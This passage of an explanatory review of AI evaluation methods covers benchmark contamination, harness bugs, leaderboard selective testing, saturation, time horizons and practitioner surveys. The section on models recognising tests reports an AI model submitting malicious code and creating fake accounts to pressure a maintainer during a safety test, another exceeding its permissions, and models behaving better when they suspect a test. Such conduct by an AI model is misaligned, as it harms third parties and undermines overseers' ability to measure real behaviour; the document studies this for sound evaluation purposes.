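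The 100% figure for MBPP needs careful interpretation. One of the exercises is to flatten a nested list, which many programming courses teach. A model that learns this from ordinary code is learning to program as well as preparing for the test. Each exercise also had up to 100 candidate duplicates from each of five datasets, and the first judging model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, nearly every exercise would get at least one false match, so the 100% figure depends heavily on the second check.

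Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by training models on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and testing them on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimate for real data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, but this was a weak check because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it.

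These experiments show that contamination at a realistic rate can raise a score. The researchers had to write the MuSR duplicates themselves because the search found none in the data, so the experiments don't show that Olmo 3's own MuSR score was 10 points too high.

### Faults in the evaluation software

Zhao and colleagues studied problems people reported in 57 evaluation harnesses. They collected 19,638 GitHub issues, which include bug reports, requests and questions, and kept the 16,560 that concerned running an evaluation. They labelled a sample of 377 by hand, adjusted a language model's instructions until its labels largely matched theirs, and used it to classify the rest.

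The largest share of the problems, 41.4%, arose while users were connecting the harness to models, datasets and judges. The most common causes were missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and failure to check for invalid inputs or results (17.2%). Calculation errors caused 8.3%, and over half of these occurred during scoring.

That 8.3% may understate the problem, because users notice when a program crashes, but a wrong score can look normal. One library miscalculated how well a model marks out objects in an image. It should have divided the correctly marked area by the total area that either the model or the answer key had marked, but it divided by the key's area alone. If a road fills 20% of a picture and the model labels the whole picture as road, the correct score is 20%, but the library's formula gives 100%. In another harness, a test of social bias relied on certain answers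 always being in the same position, and it misclassified more than 8,000 of them when someone used a dataset with a different layout.

The number of issues shows how often people report each kind of problem, not how serious it is. A single scoring error in a popular harness could affect more published results than hundreds of requests for new features.

Only 13 of the 57 harnesses (22.8%) can report the uncertainty in a score. Users of the others have to calculate it themselves, which may be one reason so few benchmark papers include it. Just 5 harnesses (8.8%) can warn users when a score has dropped since the last run.

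### Settings missing from published results

Batzner and colleagues collected results in a shared format, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. In 98% of the rows, the inference platform (the service that ran the model) is missing or marked as unknown. Epoch AI's experiments with different providers, described earlier, showed that the choice of platform can affect the score.

The 98% partly reflects a few very large sources. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight, an average of 27% of rows included the platform, and 23% included temperature, the same share as maximum reply length. By either count, most published scores lack settings another team would need to reproduce them.

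A score with a missing setting may still be correct, since the evaluator may have used a sensible temperature and not recorded it. But if two published scores for the same model differ, readers often can't tell whether the settings explain the difference. The collection contains the results that contributors could find and convert, so it is not a random sample.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

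Selective publication is harder to detect than a missing setting, because readers may not know that the unpublished scores exist. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

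Picking the best of several scores favours lucky ones. Suppose a company tests equally good versions of a model, and chance gives each score a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 6 points with two versions, 15 with ten and 20 with 27, while testing only one version gives no such advantage.

To test this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference is within the normal margin of error. That is correct, since the 17-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 15. But the reply does not answer the criticism, because a company can exploit chance differences by choosing the higher score.

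LMArena also argues that testing many versions gives only a small, temporary advantage. It estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain fades as people vote on the released model. If the early votes stay in the calculation, an equal number of new votes would halve the gain. LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in if the company tested more than ten versions at once. It objects that the paper's much larger simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differ. The paper also reports this gain inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

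Collecting more votes does not remove real differences between versions. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena considers it good if testing helps companies find their best model. The software developer Simon Willison, replying to an earlier LMArena statement, said that letting companies test dozens of versions and hide the losing scores encourages them to game the ranking. Publishing those scores would also help readers judge how good a company's models usually are.

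Singh and colleagues and LMArena also disagree about access to the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with open weights together received 29.7%. They also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the official list of retired models had only 47. LMArena replies that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and applies to everyone, that large companies submit more models because they make more, and that it deliberately shows the best models more often. It agreed to mark retired models clearly.

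Access to Arena data matters because models' win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% as the share of that data in their training went from zero to 70%. But LMArena points out that these win rates come from ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as the judge. The gain on the real leaderboard, where people vote, could be different.

### Developers' scores and outsiders' scores

A developer usually knows best how to run its own model, but it also chooses the settings and which scores to publish. An outside evaluator can test all models the same way, but may run some of them badly. On GPQA-Diamond, as described earlier, developers' scores and Epoch AI's mostly agreed.

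Agent benchmarks leave more room for disagreement. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%. If it failed all 16 omitted tasks, its score on the remaining 484 would be 82.6%, and if it solved all 16, it would be 79.3%. The choice of tasks alone could therefore produce a gap of two or three points between a developer's score and Epoch AI's.

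An outside organisation's score is not always independent of the developer. Chatbot Arena collected the votes itself, but the companies decided which of their private versions to release, and so which scores the public saw. Auditors can have interests too. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark when it criticised SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI's models compete on both coding tests it withdrew from. These interests are a reason to look for a second audit. Several auditors with different interests all found many faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

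Some evaluators keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and OpenAI now favours tests that experts write in private. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on organisations that hide part of their procedure. Secrecy makes contamination less likely but errors harder to find. Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because 731 of its tasks were public. With a private test, they have to trust the organisation that wrote it or persuade it to allow an audit.

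## Observations over time: tests and models that keep changing

Even a faultless benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score about the same. Evaluators call this saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* to find out how common it is. They started with benchmarks that large developers used in 61 reports between 2022 and 2025, added widely cited ones, and kept only those with a clear scoring procedure and up-to-date results for several models.

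### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the differences between its top models' scores are too small to be statistically reliable and those scores are close to the highest that seems attainable. If the top scores are just as close together but low, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better model may still score clearly higher.

They measure this by comparing the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

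R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE  and  index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is 1 if the five models score the same, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to SE. Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

That count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. The usual formula uses the number of questions, but they use its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 91% and the fifth 89% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions. Their formula treats it as having 100 questions, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points and an index of 0.80, so the benchmark counts as saturated. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.4 points, which makes the same gap nearly five standard errors wide and the index practically zero.

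Under the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, though their order hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a saturated benchmark from one where progress has stalled.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Larger benchmarks were less saturated than smaller ones, partly because the index depends on standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to take longer to saturate than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Of the benchmarks under two years old, 42.9% were saturated,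 compared with 54.5% of those over five, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A saturated benchmark can still be informative, because if it was a valid test, the top models have mastered what it measures. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, argued that even a benchmark that models have already solved when it comes out reduces uncertainty about what they can do. MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, was nearly solved before its release. Models solved many of the early tasks during development, including a program of about 16,000 lines that the benchmark's developer guessed would take an engineer several weeks to rebuild.

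### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Akhtar and colleagues cited it as an example of an expert-written benchmark that had long stayed unsaturated. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It puts an agent into small games without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve all the games, but the leading models at the time scored under 1%.

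In early summer the best score was still only 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that the scaffold caused part of the difficulty. OpenAI's scaffold kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compressed conversations that grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official scaffold, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

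ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, now reports results from two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, it uses the memory features its provider designed for it.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | Under 1% | – |
| About June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
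| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores come from ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Reasoning effort made a large difference only in the standard set-up. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% in the adapted one. The adapted runs were also cheaper at every level of effort. A model that loses its reasoning after each request has to rely on its notes and work out the rest again.

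Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated therefore depends on the set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra can't improve on its score in the adapted set-up. In the standard set-up, it still trailed Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79% according to another of Mowshowitz's posts, so the test can still separate leading models. ARC Prize prefers the standard set-up for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface. But it changed the standard prompt around June to explicitly invite models to carry information forward, so the scores in the standard column may not all come from the same procedure.

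### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

A percentage can't rise above 100, but a measure of task length has no such limit. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The basic method assumes that

log-odds of success = β(log h − log t)

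where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to the item response model described earlier, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the difficulty of the task.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

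Time horizons have no upper limit, but any set of tasks can measure them only up to a point. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model completes nearly all of them, its horizon is clearly long, but the results give little idea of how long. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there were few very long tasks and that their human times were more often guesses than measurements.

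Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grew with task length would change the trend. This could happen if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether they did.

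The same proportional increase in human time can also be a harder step for a model at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth in horizons may have required less improvement than the chart suggests.

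Decision-makers might prefer to know how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring this 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could badly distort the result. For example, if 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could succeed on 99% of the whole set.

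### When the model changes or disappears

Many leading models run only on computers that their developers or other providers control. These companies can replace a model with a newer version under the same name, or withdraw it. An old score then describes a system that nobody outside the company can run.

A model's name alone may not identify which version somebody tested. In its index of model capabilities, Epoch AI treats versions of GPT-4o released on different days as separate models and never combines their scores. An undated published result for "GPT-4o" could belong to any of them.

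An evaluator can look for an unannounced update by asking a model the same questions at intervals, but small changes are hard to detect. In the earlier GPQA-Diamond example, a single run had a standard error of 1.2 points on the fixed set of questions. The difference between two runs has a standard error of 1.7 points, so a change of less than about 3.4 points could easily be chance. Averaging ten runs on each occasion would lower that threshold to about 1.1 points. Even a clear change may come from the provider's software instead of the model, since providers running the same open model get different scores.

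Withdrawing a model can make disagreements about its score permanent, such as the unexplained ten-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. While a model is available, somebody can vary the settings until the two results agree. Once it is withdrawn, researchers have only the records. If the evaluator saved every reply, they can mark the replies again under a different rule or with a different grader, as when a judge model is withdrawn. But they can't ask the old model new questions, so they can't score it on a newer test.

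Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem as long as somebody also keeps the software that runs them. For hosted models, an evaluator can at best record the exact version and date, save the replies, and run old and new versions side by side before the old one disappears.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Some models write in their reasoning that they are in a test. This recognition is a particular problem for safety tests, which are supposed to predict what a model will do when the consequences are real.

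Suppose a model recognises a share q of the test situations. If it misbehaves at rate m₁ in those and at rate m₂ in the rest, the evaluator observes

q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₂

A model might misbehave in 2% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the observed rate is 8.4%. If a later version recognises 60%, the observed rate falls to 5.2%, even though the model would behave just as badly in real use.

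In July 2026, during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute describes replays of the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also more often identified the situation as a test. Their lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

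The same question arises for developers' own safety results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. To interpret the improvement, readers would also need to know how often each model suspected it was being tested.

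Counting such remarks measures recognition only roughly. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention that it may be in a test without acting on this. An evaluator can make the test more realistic, or tell the model that the situation is real, as the institute did. But the model may still recognise the test, and each change creates a new test whose results cannot be compared directly with the old ones.

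### Secret and renewed questions

ARC Prize and other evaluators keep some of their questions secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports top scores only on private and semi-private tasks, to limit overfitting and contamination.

Keeping test questions private doesn't stop saturation, though. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in the foundation's competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Competitors had not seen the tasks, but they had a year to build systems for puzzles of that kind. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but this is weak evidence because only 4 of their 60 benchmarks had private questions.

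Questions are also harder to keep secret when testing hosted models, because they must be sent to the company that runs the model. The winning competition programs avoid this because they can run offline. In either case, only the organisation that holds the questions can test another model on them, so outsiders can't repeat its comparisons.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend renewing benchmarks regularly, for example by replacing some of the hidden questions. This limits how long developers can prepare for any one set. But scores from different editions are comparable only if the editions are equally hard, which is difficult to ensure even when many tasks stay the same.

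When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version of GPT-4, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

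METR could measure this shift because it could run models from several years on the revised tasks. It did not rerun models from before 2023, so the earliest part of its trend still uses results from the old tasks. An evaluator who changes the questions after an old model becomes unavailable cannot directly compare that model's results on the old and new questions.

### Linking old tests to new ones

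Two models can be compared without taking the same test if other models' results link the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* by applying the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items, after adjusting for guessing. Each model has a single capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which serves as its discrimination.

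Suppose model A took only an old test and scored 70%, model C took only a new test and scored 60%, and model B took both, scoring 90% on the old and 30% on the new. If both slopes are 1, B's two scores imply that the new test is 3.0 units harder than the old one. A is 1.3 units below B, and C is 1.3 units above B. The formula predicts that A would score 10% on the new test, even if A is no longer available.

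An error in the linking scores affects every comparison that relies on them. If B had trained on the old test and would otherwise have scored 80%, the new test is really only 2.2 units harder. The method would then overstate C's lead over A by 0.8 units, and the same error would affect every later model tested only on the new set. Using many benchmarks and models reduces the effect of one bad link, but it won't remove a bias that most of the older tests share.

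The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method. Ho and colleagues originally connected about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and the index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four scores and adjusts for known errors in the questions. It found, for instance, faults in 43% of the questions in the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark. In simulated data, the method could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months.

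Epoch AI uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across different settings to show the upper end of the model's ability. If it applied this rule to ARC-AGI-3, which is not in the index, it would keep GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% and discard its score of 70.3%. The index therefore doesn't compare models under identical conditions, which allows it to compare them over many years.

The index also gives each model a single number, so it doesn't distinguish between kinds of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on it. In November 2026, Epoch AI also gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand, as it describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. Someone choosing a model for that kind of work would learn more from these results than from the index.

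### Open-ended work graded by people

Most tasks in these benchmarks have answers that a program can check, but code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the whole work instead of running automatic tests.

METR's November update therefore includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI also tested six models on its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

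These results show weaknesses that a long time horizon would not suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure those horizons directly, and part from test tasks being tidier than ordinary work.

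Hand-graded work is harder to compare across organisations and over time. Epoch AI applies the standard it sets for its own staff, and another employer would choose other tasks and accept different work. If the staff or their expectations change, next year's scores will mean something different even if the tasks stay the same. Epoch AI could have its graders re-mark some old work without telling them which model produced it, but that takes more expert time.

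Some evaluators drop the fixed set of tasks and follow one long attempt at a realistic project. Researchers have begun to call these open-world evaluations. In an experiment at Anthropic, for example, Nicholas Carlini had AI build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI had the impression that Carlini ended the experiment largely on a gut feeling, when progress seemed to stall and attempts to make the code faster introduced bugs.

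A success in such a trial is good evidence that a model can do the work at least once, with the help it received. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with a larger budget or another attempt. To compare a second model fairly, the evaluator would have to give it the same budget and human help, and decide when to stop in the same way. Even then, one attempt by each model would not be enough to estimate how much the result varies by chance.

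## Interviews and surveys of people who run evaluations

Published results rarely record why somebody chose a test or how they decided that a model was good enough, so some researchers have asked the people who decide. Their answers in interviews and surveys are good evidence of their purposes, habits and obstacles, but poor evidence of whether their evaluations are any good. People may also describe their work as tidier than it is. Even somebody who accurately reports picking a model after reading a few replies may not know whether another model would have served their customers better. Someone would have to compare the choice with what happened afterwards to find out.

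### Papers and products

Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, interviewed 18 people who worked on systems that generate text, then surveyed 61. They recruited through email and social media and asked people to pass the request on. About three-quarters of the survey respondents were professors, researchers or graduate students.

In the survey, 77% said that one goal of their evaluation was to report results in a paper. Respondents could name several goals, so this may not have been the main one for all of them. When asked what guided their evaluations, 55% put existing standards and practices among their top three considerations, while 29% included performance in real use.

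Among survey respondents, 54% thought it good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible and 50% considered such metrics reliable, while 71% trusted their own reading of the output. Most read generated texts regularly, but only 38% of those usually followed a formal method. When asked what makes a text generator good, some interviewees named a metric, such as perplexity. Zhou and colleagues warn that people who confuse a quality with its measure can no longer ask whether the measure is suitable.

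For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues asked 19 people in the United States what they learned about models from benchmarks. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All three groups used benchmarks to compare models, and they were more likely to reject a model for a bad score than to accept one for a good score. In research, a higher score was often enough. One interviewee said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published.

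People in product and policy work usually needed to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, which they couldn't learn by comparing it with other models. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people. Many interviewees wrote their own tests or relied on people to try the model out.

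### How product teams evaluate

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 evaluators between February and May 2025. The evaluators worked at organisations from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies, and were building products on models that other companies had trained. Some consulted public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, but none ran a full benchmark suite to evaluate a product. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts such as lawyers, and 12 began with "vibe checks", informal trials to see whether the output feels right.

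A vibe check can be systematic. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, judged whether each reply sounded like that character, and recorded marks in a large spreadsheet. The marks still depended on one person's taste. Another interviewee, who worked on a voice system for cars, described a model doing something only roughly related to a user's request. The technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted.

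Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One team measured groundedness, or how well the customer's documents support a chatbot's answers. An interviewee asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, and nobody had a plan. The fault might lie in the prompt, the model, its settings or the software that finds the documents. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one of these at a time and measuring the effect. This is sound advice, but it can miss faults that arise only from a combination, like the interactions between models and scaffolds in the factorial experiments.

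They also disagree with earlier researchers, who treated informal reading as a stopgap until better metrics were available. They see some of it as necessary because the systems' output varies and often has no single correct answer. The interviews show that teams find vibe checks useful, but not that teams using them build better products. People who agree to discuss evaluation are probably more interested in it than most, and the sample may have missed teams that had given up on formal evaluation.

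In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) conducted 26 interviews and collected 332 survey responses at Microsoft, and identified 19 ways in which product teams were trying to assure quality. A survey of 27 AI product companies in *AlphaEval* (2026) suggests that many still lacked a settled method. Nineteen of the companies left testing to developers as a side task, seven had no explicit criteria, and seventeen had little confidence that model updates improved their products.

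*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents already in use or on trial. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. One team adapted its dialogue agent to each client's own tools and local language, so no standard benchmark would fit. Another, whose agent helped clinicians get insurance approval, learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

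Pan and colleagues also surveyed people working on 86 such systems, and 74% of those who answered the question on methods said they used human checking. Only 31 people answered it, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The researchers recruited through their own events and networks, so the sample was not random. They also left out abandoned projects, so the study can't show whether successful teams evaluated their agents differently from unsuccessful ones.

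### Criteria drift

Some teams have no fixed criteria because they don't yet know what they want. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a study in which nine industry practitioners tried a tool for building automatic graders. The tool uses a language model to suggest criteria and write several possible checks for each. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

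Most participants worked on a supplied task, in which a model extracted names from 100 tweets. As they graded, five of the nine both wanted to add criteria for faults they had not expected and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had started by requiring every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's output they wanted to require only that most items were. Another participant had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike". People need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

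Suppose a company wants a chatbot to answer emails about late parcels. Before seeing any replies, the manager writes two rules: the reply must state the delivery policy correctly, and it must apologise. While grading, the manager notices apologies to customers who had given the wrong address, and decides to require one only when the company was at fault. Some replies also promise delivery on a particular day, which the company can't guarantee, so the manager adds a rule against such promises. Two models each answer the same 100 emails:

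| Replies out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the original rules | 80 | 76 |
| Now fail for promising a date | 15 | 0 |
| Now pass without an apology | 10 | 8 |
| Pass the final rules | 75 | 84 |

Model A wins under the original rules and model B under the final ones. If the standard had been written in advance, model A would have won even though it makes promises the company can't keep. The manager might have thought of a rule about promises earlier, but might never have done so if they had read only model B's replies. The criteria therefore depend partly on which models the grader has seen.

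A standard could instead specify how graders arrive at the criteria. They would read a trial batch of replies from several models, revise the criteria, finalise them, and then grade new replies from every model. If a later model failed in a new way, they would have to issue a new version of the criteria and regrade the older models' replies. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), whose interviewees included builders of banking chatbots, proposes a related approach for single products, in which the test set grows as developers refine the prompt.

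Drift can improve criteria or weaken them. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit the model, and we can't tell which from their grades. A product team can reasonably accept either, but a regulator should be wary of relaxing a safety rule because models keep breaking it. The study was small, and most sessions used the same task, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how often it changes which model ranks first.

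### Six research traditions

Evaluators also come from fields that ask different questions. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, classified more than 125 papers by their goals, methods and research cultures, and identified six traditions:

| Tradition | Main goal | Typical method | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare systems | Average score on fixed tasks | 72 |
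| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about behaviour | Tasks that rule out other explanations | 18 |
| Construct-oriented | Measure an underlying ability | Statistical models, tasks from cognitive science | 15 |
| "Evals" | Find unsafe behaviour | Red teaming, worst cases | 13 |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Guarantee reliable behaviour | Formal definitions, limits on failure | 10 |
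| Real-world impact | Measure effects on people's work | Trials with and without AI | 4 |

Burden and colleagues use "evals" only for safety testing, a narrower sense than the usual one. They chose the papers partly for variety, so the numbers don't measure how common each tradition is across the field. A few papers belong to more than one tradition.

Each tradition has its own weakness. Benchmark results may not carry over to other tasks, and a red team that finds no dangerous behaviour has not shown that there is none. Construct-oriented tests often borrow theories of human psychology that may not fit AI systems, which puts their construct validity in doubt. Formal guarantees require understanding how a system works, and nobody understands most leading models well enough to provide them. Trials with people are slow, so their results may arrive after newer models have replaced the ones tested.

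These communities can also use the same term differently. Burden and colleagues note that when developers and regulators talk about "capability evaluations", they often want to know whether a system is safe to release, while organisations adopting AI want to know whether it can do a particular job. The European Union's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring what a model can do and for identifying risks.

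### Why a developer, a buyer and a regulator want different tests

Suppose the parcel company's chatbot is now a commercial product. Its developer changes the prompt several times a week and needs to know quickly whether each change helped. Testing each version on a fixed set of a few hundred emails, marked automatically, is a good choice and is close to benchmarking. The set must detect small differences between versions and show which kinds of email went wrong, but it doesn't have to represent every customer.

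A retailer thinking of buying the chatbot has to decide whether it would do better than the current staff, and at what cost. The developer's score doesn't help with this, because it measures the chatbot only against its earlier versions. The retailer could run a real-world impact study by giving the chatbot a random share of customer emails for a month, then comparing solved problems, complaints and costs with those of the staff. Such a study would be too slow for the developer, and its result might not apply to a bank.

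A regulator may care most about rare failures, such as revealing one customer's address to another. Suppose the chatbot answers 500 randomly chosen emails without doing this. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, which is 0.6% for 500 emails. A service that answers a million emails a year could still reveal thousands of addresses. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the regulator would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. A red team could find the fault much sooner by trying to provoke it, but its success rate would not show how often ordinary customers would encounter the fault.

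All three tests are reasonable, and none can replace the others. But evaluators don't always start from the decision somebody has to make. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) points out that existing practice strongly shapes evaluators' choices and may not give decision-makers the information they need.

The three could still share some evidence. If the developer published every reply and its settings, the retailer could look at emails like its own and the regulator could look for near misses. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a reporting tool on this principle, with separate views of the same records for researchers and policy readers. They interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff between February and April 2026, and asked which information they could not do without. Ten of the 12 discussed the detail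 lost when benchmark results are reduced to a single score.

### Obstacles for independent evaluators

Regulators and buyers often want results from someone other than the developer, but such results are scarce. In the records Reuel and colleagues collected, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

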